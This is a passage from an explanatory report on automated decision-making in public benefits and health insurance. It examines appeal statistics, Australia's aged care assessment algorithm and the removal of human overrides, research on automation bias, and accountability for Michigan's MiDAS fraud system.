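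Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the organisation's own standards. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so it should welcome proof that an applicant will. But the researchers accept that the organisation's interests often conflict with the applicant's. A landlord with 50 applicants for one flat, for example, loses almost nothing by wrongly refusing a good tenant.

### Whether access to evidence helps people win

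*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) distinguishes being told the reason for a decision from being able to check it. A borrower who is refused a loan may understand that her debts were too high for her income but still have no way to verify the figures.

To see how much this matters, Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory challenges from 2012 to 2025, including Robodebt and the Arkansas and Idaho care cases. The challenges came from legal databases, regulators' enforcement records, academic surveys, journalism and campaign groups' case lists. Each was a formal challenge to a decision in which software played a material part. A win meant a judgment, a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. The table leaves out 48 unresolved cases.

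| Evidence the challengers obtained | Wins | Resolved cases | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 11 | 9% |
| Partial | 56 | 58 | 97% |
| Full | 45 | 51 | 88% |

All six defeats with full evidence were cases against online platforms, which Stewart attributes to their legal immunity. None of the 58 partial-access cases was in that area. The single win without evidence came in California in 2021, when public outcry led the state to reverse mass lockouts from unemployment benefits. (Another table in the paper has 13 resolved cases without evidence, still with one win.)

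The quality of the organisation's explanation seemed to make no difference. Among cases with evidence, challengers won 94% of the time whether they received a detailed explanation or none. All four challengers with a detailed explanation but no evidence lost, though four cases are too few to prove much.

The gap between 9% and 97% does not show that access to evidence causes people to win, because judges may grant access more often in cases that are already strong. Suppose 100 strong cases win 90% of the time and 100 weak ones win 10% of the time, with or without access. If judges grant access in 90 of the strong cases and 10 of the weak ones, the cases with access win 82% of the time and those without it win 18%, although access had no effect.

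Stewart acknowledges this problem and calls the findings diagnostic, not causal. Lawyers may never file cases they cannot prove, claimants may drop a case when the evidence disappoints them, and companies may settle to avoid disclosure. The coding adds to the problem because one researcher did all of it and counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier for people with strong cases. In some cases, the recorded success was access itself, as in Dutch cases against Uber and Ola under data protection law.

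The argument for giving people evidence must therefore rest mostly on fairness and on the need to find errors. Whatever happened in the 168 cases, an applicant whose lender lists a repaid loan as still owed cannot correct the error without seeing the record.

### Letting people test the system

All three 2026 papers propose letting people run the system on facts they choose. The applicant with the repaid loan could enter debts of £12,000, see a score of 610, and send the lender proof of repayment. Stewart suggests giving people 30 days to request access and letting them run up to 50 tests on the version of the software that made the decision. Huang and Grote would add caseworkers to help people decide what to test, since people may not realise which facts about them are relevant.

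Companies object that enough queries could reveal their models or private information about the people in the training data. People could also learn which answers lead to approval, and those with money and education would probably do so most easily. Limiting queries reduces these risks but makes errors harder to find. For fraud detection, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests.

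Some critics would rather have independent experts certify whole systems, as regulators do with medicines. Grote has himself argued for this with another co-author. Certification could find faults that no applicant would think to test for, but a certified system still gives the wrong answer about someone whose record is wrong.

Testing by individuals, by contrast, can miss a bad rule. A Robodebt claimant who entered her correct annual income would have got the same false debt each time. To find the fault, she would have needed to know that the software divided her income by 26. Civio likewise found BOSCO's errors by reading its specification, and later won access to the source code.

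### Appeals against private Medicare plans

The best figures on how often people appeal come from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. About half of its members are in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. These plans often require prior authorisation, so the insurer must approve a treatment before paying for it. The figures cover all denials, whether or not software played a part.

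Medicare Advantage plans received nearly 53 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million, or 7.7%. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. The plans partly or fully reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* reports that in 2025 Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed decisions, compared with 47% in private Medicaid plans and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The drop from 80.7% may not be a real change, because the newer figures cover only 14 insurers across the three markets and come from data the insurers posted on their own websites, according to MedCity News' *Insurers Denied 12%-18% of Prior Authorization Requests in 2025* (2026). The latest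 available figure for the share of denials appealed is 11.5%, from 2024.

It is tempting to conclude that about 80% of all denials are wrong. But the people who appealed are not a random sample, and nobody reviewed the other 88.5% of denials. If every reversal counts as an error and every upheld denial as correct, the overall error rate is:

error rate = 0.115 × 0.807 + 0.885 × error rate among denials nobody appealed

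The first part is 9.3%, and the rest depends on an unknown number.

| Assumed error rate among denials nobody appealed | Error rate of all denials | Wrong denials in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.3% | 380,000 |
| 10% | 18.1% | 740,000 |
| 40% | 44.7% | 1.8 million |
| 80.7% | 80.7% | 3.3 million |

Doctors probably appeal when they expect to win, which would make the denials they don't appeal less likely to be wrong than the ones they do. But some patients with good cases are too ill to appeal, or pay for the treatment themselves. A reversal doesn't always mean the insurer made a mistake, because the doctor may have sent a missing test result with the appeal.

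Reviewing a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed, makes it possible to estimate how many are wrong. The federal health department's inspector general reviewed such a sample of 250 denials from June 2019 and reported in 2022 that 13% of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the share of appeals that succeed, but if the same rate applied in 2024, about 530,000 denials that year would have been wrong.

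### The nH Predict lawsuits

The same statistical problem appears in a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients will need care, for example in a nursing home after a hospital stay. The tool comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought. In 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it stopped paying for care based on the tool's estimates instead of doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth said the tool was only a guide and that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria. Members of Humana's plans brought a similar case.

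According to Stewart, both cases were ongoing at the end of 2024, and the claimants had obtained partial evidence. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but allowed two to continue, both based on the company's contract with members.

The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, fewer than two in every thousand denials were reversed on appeal, and the reversal rate doesn't show how many of the 998 that weren't appealed were wrong.

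Better evidence would come from comparing the tool's estimate for each patient with the date the plan stopped paying and the date the doctors recommended. If payments ended on the estimated date for patients recovering at very different speeds, staff were probably following the tool. The insurer has these records for all its patients, but each patient sees at most their own.

### What individual appeals can reveal

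A small loss may not be worth an appeal. If an agency wrongly cuts 100,000 people's benefits by £15 a month, it withholds £18 million a year, but few of them will spend days on forms and phone calls to recover £15. This is another reason not to take a low number of appeals as proof that a system works.

When someone stands to lose a lot, waiting for an appeal can be worse than the effort of making one. A patient whose plan stops paying for a nursing home has to leave or run up a bill while waiting for a decision. A successful appeal can get the bill covered, but a patient who went home will still have missed weeks of treatment.

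Legal help is also scarce. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. A trade secrecy claim like the one that kept Idaho's scoring booklet out of hearings is hard to overcome without a lawyer. In one of Stewart's breakdowns, government agencies obtained evidence in all 34 of their resolved cases, while people with a private lawyer or no lawyer failed to obtain any evidence in 9 of 32.

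Appeals are still worth having, partly because they bring in information the agency lacks. Leila's payslip is better evidence of her pay than anything in the council's database. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that even an accurate system needs a credible review process, because people judge authority by whether they can challenge it as well as by its results. This argument concerns what people will accept, though, and a polite hearing could also lead someone to accept a wrong decision.

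An agency can learn more from appeals by recording why each one succeeded. If 40 of the council's 50 successful appeals in a month involved duplicate payroll reports, the council could search for every other household with a duplicate and restore their support without waiting for them to appeal. Abiri similarly wants remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual result.

Medicare's inspector general has begun to use appeals in this way. In June 2026 it reported that 19 insurers had denied 12% of requests for skilled nursing care, with rates at individual insurers ranging from 0.4% to 23%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026). Differences in patients seem unlikely to explain such a wide range. The inspector general also found that insurers reversed an extremely high share of these denials on appeal, and told Medicare's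 managers to address any problems in the initial reviews, according to AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*. But the totals insurers must now publish combine all medical services except prescription drugs, so outsiders cannot use them to find a problem with nursing care.

A reversal helps other people only if somebody acts on it. The Australian government failed to act on Terry Carney's 2017 ruling on Robodebt.

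## Human review and the power to override

Human review means that someone examines an automated result before or after it takes effect. An override is the legal and technical power to replace that result. Agencies often respond to worries about automated decisions by saying that a person checks the result, but how much this protects people depends on what the reviewer can see and do. For example, a reviewer without the power to override can notice that a man's care hours are far too low and still have to send him the letter notifying him of those hours.

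### What a reviewer needs

Suppose software gives an 84-year-old woman too little home care. If the nurse who visited her checks the result before it takes effect, the woman loses nothing, but the agency must pay to have every case checked, including the correct ones. If an officer looks at her file only after she complains, the agency has far fewer cases to check. But she gets too little care while she waits, and an equally frail neighbour who doesn't complain gets no review.

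An agency can also have a clerk approve her result in a batch with several hundred others. The file then records a human decision, although nobody examined her case. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody can read a medical file in that time. Cigna said the process sped up payment for common tests and did not deny anyone care, since the treatment had already taken place. But the patient could still get the bill.

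Besides time, a reviewer needs independent information, because someone who sees only what the software used has little reason to reach a different answer. HMRC's PAYE check, for example, could catch wrong matches because it did not rely on the flight data. The reviewer also has to be competent to judge the information, and HMRC doubted that its temporary staff were. Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to change the result, and must not suffer for using it.

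Penalties for overriding a decision can be subtle. A clerk who has to explain every override to a manager, but never an approval, has a reason to approve. From 2014, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Lack of time and fear of supervisors may have contributed to the low rate.

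A low override rate could also mean the software is nearly always right. An agency can find out by slipping in some results it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of harmless bags.

### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Assessors in Australia's aged care system have much of what a reviewer needs. They are trained, they question the older person directly, and they can spend up to three hours on a complex case (though they do about 24% of assessments by telephone, which tells them less about how someone copes at home). But since 1 November 2025 they have had no authority to change the level of ongoing home care that the software produces.

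The programme, Support at Home, pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and help with showering. An assessor enters answers about a person's health, mobility and circumstances into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An algorithm then places people who qualify in one of eight funding levels, worth from about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year.

A separate algorithm assigns a priority category, which determines how long the person waits for the money. The algorithm uses information such as the person's living arrangements, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home* (2025). The target wait ranges from one month to seven or eight months, depending on the category. The Inspector-General of Aged Care, who monitors the system, reports in *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) that 100,191 people were waiting for an ongoing place at the end of March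 2026. The median time from first applying to receiving services was almost a year. A wrong priority category can therefore delay someone's care by months, even if the funding level is right.

The best official account of how the algorithm works comes from internal papers that the department released under freedom of information law, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026). The funding calculation has three layers:

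1. The person's functional abilities.
2. How well the person's needs are already met, for example by relatives.
3. "Compounding factors", which make a case more complex than others with similar abilities and help.

The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers. The third uses regression equations (formulas with weights estimated from past data), which the rules do not include. *Aged care single assessment system*, from the national audit office (ANAO), calls the whole system a rules-based algorithm. It is rules-based in that the same answers always give the same level, but the third layer resembles Idaho's care formula more than an ordinary legal rule.

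On paper, a human still makes the decision, because the law gives it to an "assessment delegate". The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* describes a Senate hearing at which the independent senator David Pocock asked what that person was for. Julia Atkinson, a department official, replied that the delegate's decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers describe the person accurately. This review of the inputs can catch a box ticked by mistake, but it cannot correct a formula that produces the wrong level from the right answers.

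Assessors can also type notes, but the algorithm does not use them. Suppose an assessor writes that a man's daughter, who washes and dresses him every morning, is moving abroad next month. If the form has no box for expected changes like this, the note can affect his support plan but not the budget for it.

### Why the department ended overrides

In May 2025, the department's guide still allowed assessors to accept or adjust the tool's results, according to the aged care news site HelloCare (2025), and the software had buttons for doing so. The department changed its assessment manual on 31 October, the day before the new system began. After that, assessors could use the override only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. They could not use it to move someone from level 3 to level 4, and the department made no exception for First Nations people.

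The department's legal reason was that the new rules prescribe the criteria for each level and do not allow a different one. But the government wrote those rules, and its reason for wanting them matters more. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the Senate hearing that under the old system people with similar needs got very different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors put 20% to 25% of people with home care packages at the highest of the four old levels, but in some jurisdictions they put up to 60% there. Older or sicker populations could explain some of this gap, but it is too large to dismiss.

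The other reason was money. Pugh said the old system gave some people more than they needed, and cited A$4 billion in unspent package funds. People may also leave money unspent because they cannot find a provider, so the figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, the budget is limited, which makes overrides more complicated than for a benefit that everyone eligible receives. If 100 places become available this month and an assessor moves one woman to the front of the queue, someone else waits longer. The Inspector-General of Aged Care accepts that the algorithm is intended to make assessments consistent, but thinks that many features of the programme also serve to ration care and limit spending.

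Assessors still use their judgement when they cannot override the result. The department tells them to use clinical judgement when they fill in the form, so two assessors can describe the same person differently and get different levels. An assessor who thinks the result is too low may also be tempted to go back and choose answers that raise it. This is effectively a hidden override, and it is worse than an open one because it leaves false data in the records the department uses to improve the algorithm.

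The department also planned to monitor how often each organisation used the override button and to raise improper use when managing that organisation's contract. It promised to be "supportive and educational" about this. But assessment organisations share contracts worth A$1.5 billion over five years, so a manager might well discourage staff from using the button even when the manual allows it.

### What the department tested

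The department has often cited a trial of 22,000 assessments, while the tool's opponents say nobody tested it, and both claims have some basis in fact.

In 2022, assessors tried an early version on actors playing older people. A three-month national trial began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing used to build the classification system. The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. In its review, which the department released, Taylor Fry assessed whether the data were good enough to build a system that would operate alongside human funding decisions. It did not assess whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

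Taylor Fry also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3% of the 22,002 participants, or at most 660 people, completed the tool's questionnaires on incontinence or depression, probably because assessors used them only for people who met certain criteria. That leaves little data on how incontinence combines with other problems. Assessors also rarely used the memory and thinking tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

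More than 200,000 assessments from 2024-25 then informed further changes to the algorithm. According to *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a statement by Webster, an opposition politician who supports overrides, officials later confirmed to the Senate that the current version had not had a live trial before its introduction. The trials therefore supplied data for building the algorithm but did not show that the finished version gives people the right level. To test that, the department could have several experienced clinicians assess a random sample of people without seeing the algorithm's result, then compare their answers with it. If the clinicians disagreed with each other as much as with the algorithm, the department's case for consistency would be much stronger.

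### How many reviews succeed

A person who disagrees with their level has 28 days to ask the department for a review. Pugh told the Senate hearing on 1 April 2026 (Parliament of Australia, *Public Hearings*, 2026) that the department had received about 800 requests since November, had finalised 181 and had changed the decision in 24 of those.

Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that the department had finalised 606 of 989 requests by early June. It affirmed the original decision in 92 cases and varied it or set it aside in 132. People withdrew another 215 requests, and the department found that 102 had no legal standing. The success rate is about 22% if one counts all finalised requests, and about 59% if one counts only those in which the department affirmed, varied or set aside the decision.

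| Share of requests that led to a change | 1 April 2026 | Early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Of all requests received | 24 of about 800 (3%) | 132 of 989 (13%) |
| Of finalised requests | 24 of 181 (13%) | 132 of 606 (22%) |
| Of requests affirmed or changed | Unknown | 132 of 224 (59%) |

The success rate among finalised requests rose from 13% in April to 22% in June. The 13% figure for June is a share of all requests, so comparing it with the April figure would wrongly suggest that nothing had changed. Of the 425 requests that the department finalised between the two dates, it changed the outcome in 108, or 25%.

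The 59% rate best describes the chance of a changed decision for someone who makes a valid request and doesn't withdraw it. It is uncertain because the four published outcomes add up to 541, which leaves 65 finalised requests unexplained. The rate would fall to 46% if the department affirmed its decision in all 65 cases, and rise to 68% if it changed the decision in all of them. The withdrawals are also hard to interpret, since some people may have got what they wanted through a new assessment, while others may have given up or died.

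None of these percentages is the algorithm's error rate. If assessors kept to the 2024-25 pace of 200,000 assessments a year, they did roughly 117,000 in the seven months to early June, and fewer than 1% led to a request. As with Medicare denials, nobody knows how many of the other 99% were wrong. The rise in requests is more informative. People made 170 requests in all of 2024-25, under the old system, and 989 in about seven months under the new one, ten times as many per month. Publicity or other changes in the programme may explain some of the increase.

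Reviewers may also be unable to correct some errors. If the same rules bind a reviewer and the original delegate, the reviewer can fix a wrong answer on the form but has to accept whatever level the right answers produce. The review then helps someone whose assessor misheard them much more than someone whose illness the formula handles badly.

### The push to restore overrides

The clearest evidence of a fault in the formula concerns motor neurone disease, which can take a person from walking unaided to needing constant care within months. The tool repeatedly underrated the urgency of these cases, Liao writes, and on 3 June 2026 the government created a separate priority pathway for them. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has given the government more than 150 other examples of results it considers wrong. This evidence isn't neutral, because providers earn more when their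 clients get more funding, and 150 selected cases are a poor guide to the overall error rate. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* reports that Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" at what it had become.

The government first responded in June by announcing a three-month review of the tool. Egan (2026), in *Human oversight not part of IAT review*, reported that the review would not consider the main complaint, the lack of human oversight. Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, then introduced a bill to let qualified assessors change a result they thought too low. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* says the bill would also require notices to explain how the tool was used, and allow a backdated reassessment for anyone assessed since 1 November 2025.

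The bill passed the Senate around the beginning of July despite opposition from the governing Labor Party. It cannot become law without Labor's support because the party has a large majority in the lower house. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised a separate mechanism instead. The government has since added an escalation process for complex cases, which lets assessors change the information entered into the system, but they still cannot replace the funding level it produces.

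The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating in April and reported on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the findings. The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, that public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results, and that the department had not complied with two Robodebt royal commission recommendations on explaining and auditing automated decisions. The Ombudsman recommended a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department "noted" this recommendation, which does not commit it to act.

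The Ombudsman also called the IAT a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both statements can be true, because even an algorithm simple enough to explain can be opaque to people who cannot see it. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure that outside experts could use this information to reproduce people's results.

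The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct. It supports the claim that the process is unfair and opaque, but does not show whether the algorithm makes worse decisions than the assessors it overrules. The government would need to know that before choosing how much power to give back to the assessors.

The government expects a review process for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027, fourteen months after it removed the override. It has commissioned an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priorities, and intends to publish the report in the first half of 2027. The Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* (2025) gave 24 November 2026 as the reporting date for the Senate's inquiry into the wider programme.

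### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

Restoring the override would help only if assessors used it in the right cases. Psychologists have long worried about automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when other evidence suggests it is wrong. A person might also follow advice when it fits a stereotype and ignore it otherwise, a pattern Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call selective adherence.

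Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people follow an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants made decisions about renewing teachers' contracts, using a prediction that conflicted with other information about the teachers. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, and the later experiments had the same result. Participants may still have trusted both advisers too much, so these results don't show that people are good at rejecting bad advice.

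The second experiment, with 904 people, did find selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher from an ethnic minority, whoever had made it. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness might fade as people forget the scandal.

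The most encouraging evidence comes from real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. In a 2020 study, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers did pay attention to the tool, but they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

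The workers could do this because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. They needed to know only that a very low score made no sense for the case in front of them, not that the software was faulty. Australia's assessors are in a similar position because they have spoken to the person, while the algorithm uses only a set of coded answers.

People with less information of their own have done worse. In an experiment published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some got a system designed to be fair, and others got one that discriminated by gender. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, professionals said they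 put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

Kyra Wilson and colleagues got an even stronger result in the United States in 2025, when they asked 528 people to choose between job candidates. People who had no AI advice, or unbiased advice, chose candidates of each race about equally often. When the AI favoured one race, people favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The researchers had made the candidates similar in quality, which gave people little reason to reject the advice, so the 90% figure probably overstates how often people would follow the AI when one candidate is clearly better.

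The design of the review also affects how many errors people catch. In another 2025 experiment, Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions. Those who had to correct each error they reported became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to report errors. Requiring reviewers to write a long justification for each override may therefore reduce the number of overrides without improving their quality.

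### When overrides reduce accuracy

Even reviewers who catch many mistakes can make a system less accurate, because they also change some results that were right. Overrides reduce the number of wrong results only if:

share of results that are wrong × share of those that reviewers correct > share of results that are right × share of those that reviewers spoil

Suppose assessors correct 40% of the wrong results they see and spoil 5% of the right ones. This is what happens in 1,000 assessments.

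| Wrong results from the algorithm | Corrected | Right results spoiled | Wrong results after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 40 | 160 |
| 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 20 | 8 | 49 | 61 |

The same assessors can improve the results of a poor algorithm and worsen those of a good one. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI performed worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

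Nobody knows which row of the table describes the IAT, because the Ombudsman did not measure its error rate and the rate cannot be calculated from the review figures. The table also gives all errors equal weight, though leaving someone with motor neurone disease in a slow queue does far more harm than funding an extra hour of cleaning. An agency that cares mostly about severe errors should accept some needless overrides to prevent them.

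Discretion can also bring back bias. In Kentucky, judges received a risk score with a recommendation on whether to release a defendant without money bail. The economist Alex Albright found that they overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. In Allegheny County, by contrast, workers narrowed a racial gap. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went to investigation, and that the workers reduced it to 9%. The effect of discretion on bias therefore has to be measured in each place, by comparing whom reviewers overrule and in which direction.

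In aged care, the main danger is probably that confident families will argue for more care while people who live alone say nothing. The Senate's bill might make this worse, because it would let assessors raise a result but not lower one. If the budget is fixed, those increases will make people with nobody to argue for them wait longer.

The department could limit both problems by letting any assessor propose an override and having a small national team approve it, using the assessor's reasons. The team could compare similar cases from different regions, which a single assessor cannot do. If assessors referred 5% of 200,000 assessments a year and each referral took two hours to decide, the work would need about a dozen full-time staff. The department could also have a second assessor examine a random sample of people without seeing the first result. This would show how much of the old inconsistency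 had returned and how much had persisted throughout.

### Oversight as a cover for bad systems

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology policy, doubts that requiring human oversight solves the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's errors. He also argued that by assuming people can do this, the policies make it easier for governments to use faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can adopt a poor system, promise that staff will catch the mistakes, and blame the staff when they don't.

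Green would require an agency to show, before it starts using an algorithm, that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports the kind of oversight the agency proposes. The agency would then have to submit both claims to public review.

The experiments on hiring and lending support Green's first criticism. The Allegheny study is an important exception, which suggests the criticism is weaker when reviewers have their own information about the case. The second criticism fits Australia in an unusual way. Officials there blamed staff without having given them an override, so an agency can evidently shift blame without offering real oversight. When people complained about wrong results, the department replied that the algorithm relies on what assessors enter, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*.

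Another argument supports Green's position. If assessors had been able to fix bad results one at a time, there might have been fewer complaints, no Ombudsman's investigation and no independent review. The formula would have stayed as it was, and people with less determined assessors would have kept getting the wrong level.

But leaving older people with wrong results so that the faults become obvious would be harsh, and Green does not propose it. Assessors can still be allowed to override an algorithm that has been tested first. Under Green's approach, the Australian department would have had to answer, before November 2025, whether the system worked well enough without a human decision-maker, a question that Taylor Fry left out. An override would still have been useful for cases that no test anticipated. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated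 aged care assessments* (2026) likewise calls for human oversight together with transparency and review.

Overrides can also reveal a fault in the formula if the agency records what the algorithm produced, what the assessor chose instead, and why. If assessors across the country had been overriding the priority category of nearly everyone with motor neurone disease, the department could have used a monthly count of overrides by diagnosis to identify which rule to fix well before June 2026.

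## Who answers for errors and who repairs them

Finding the rule that produced a wrong result does not settle who should have prevented the error, who pays to correct it, or who compensates the people it harmed. Several organisations usually contributed to the error, and each can blame another.

### One refusal, six contributors

Suppose a state health programme counts only half of a disabled worker's earnings. Omar is disabled and earns little enough to qualify, but the state refuses him cover. He appeals a few days late and loses.

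| Party | What it did | What it can truthfully say |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Set a 30-day limit for appeals, with no exceptions | Omar would not have needed an appeal if the agency had recognised his disability. |
| Agency | Told its contractor to treat a blank disability field as "not disabled" | With a complete record, the software would have approved him. |
| Data supplier | Left the field blank | It had warned the agency that a blank meant "unknown". |
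| Software contractor | Programmed the agency's rule | The agency approved the specification. |
| Caseworker | Sent the refusal | She had no power to change the result. |
| Court | Dismissed the appeal, which arrived on day 34 | The legislature allowed no exceptions. |

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of saying who is responsible for a decision when many people contribute to it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996 and described three more obstacles to accountability: people treat bugs as unavoidable, they blame the computer instead of its makers, and software companies own their programs but disclaim liability for them. An agency can make responsibility even harder to assign by putting nobody in charge, as HMRC did with its child benefit checks.

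Omar deals only with the caseworker and the court, who have the least power to help him. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the caseworker's position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company that built it. Elish's best-known examples come from aviation and nuclear power, but Australian officials similarly blamed aged care assessors for results the assessors could not override.

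It is fairer to ask who could have prevented the error and had reason to expect it. By that test, the agency is most to blame for Omar being refused, because it knew that a blank meant "unknown" and still treated it as "not disabled". The contractor shares the blame if it also knew what a blank meant.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013 to have software decide as many cases as possible. According to *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a 2023 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, MiDAS sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to people whose claims it had flagged. It treated certain answers, or a failure to reply, as fraud. If the person did not protest within 30 days, the finding became final. The state could then recover the benefits from the person's wages or tax refunds, along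 with a penalty of up to four times the amount.

Fraud means knowingly giving false information, and failing to answer a letter does not show that someone did this. The four people in that case had stopped receiving benefits before MiDAS flagged them, so they had little reason to watch for the agency's letters. The supposed overpayments were often wrong too. In a batch of cases that staff had helped decide, the agency had averaged quarterly wages in 72% of the findings it later reversed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

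The often-quoted 93% error rate for MiDAS comes from a first batch of 22,427 cases, described in Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The agency later published results for every unappealed case in which it had imposed a fraud penalty. SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* gives the totals.

| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
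|---|---|---|
| First batch, decided by computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| All unappealed cases decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| All unappealed cases that an investigator also handled | 22,589 | 44% |
| All unappealed cases | 62,784 | 43,928 (70%) |

The best overall figure is therefore 70%. Some of these people may still have owed money, because an agency can overpay someone who has made an honest mistake. Investigators may have prevented some errors, though the cases that reached them may also have been stronger. Even so, 44% is a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud.

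These results also include the error rate among people who never appealed, which was missing for Medicare denials and Australian care assessments. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported that people appealed only 4,955 of its findings, or about 7%. The other 93% included nearly 44,000 wrong findings that individual appeals would have left in place.

### Who paid for MiDAS

In the federal lawsuit that followed, nearly everyone attributed the decisive step to someone else. The 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan sets out their positions. The agency's director had taken over in April 2014, when the software was almost fully in place. The head of policy said he had advised against the decision trees that produced fraud findings, but nobody had listened. The head of collections said she had no power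 to stop collecting.

The contractors had their own defences. CSG Government Solutions, which managed the project, had recommended a clearer questionnaire, but the agency had not adopted it. FAST Enterprises, which built the system, said it had followed the agency's instructions. It also argued that the law allowed lawsuits only against a "person", which MiDAS was not. The appeals court had already answered that argument by noting that "MiDAS did not create itself".

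The judge dismissed the claims against the head of collections and two other managers but let those against the director, the head of policy and both contractors continue. CSG had recommended spreading people's earnings over time and had helped write the requirement that MiDAS decide cases "without staff intervention". The judge reasoned that a company can be liable for someone else's decision if it contributed to that decision and could have foreseen it. He did not find that either company was liable.

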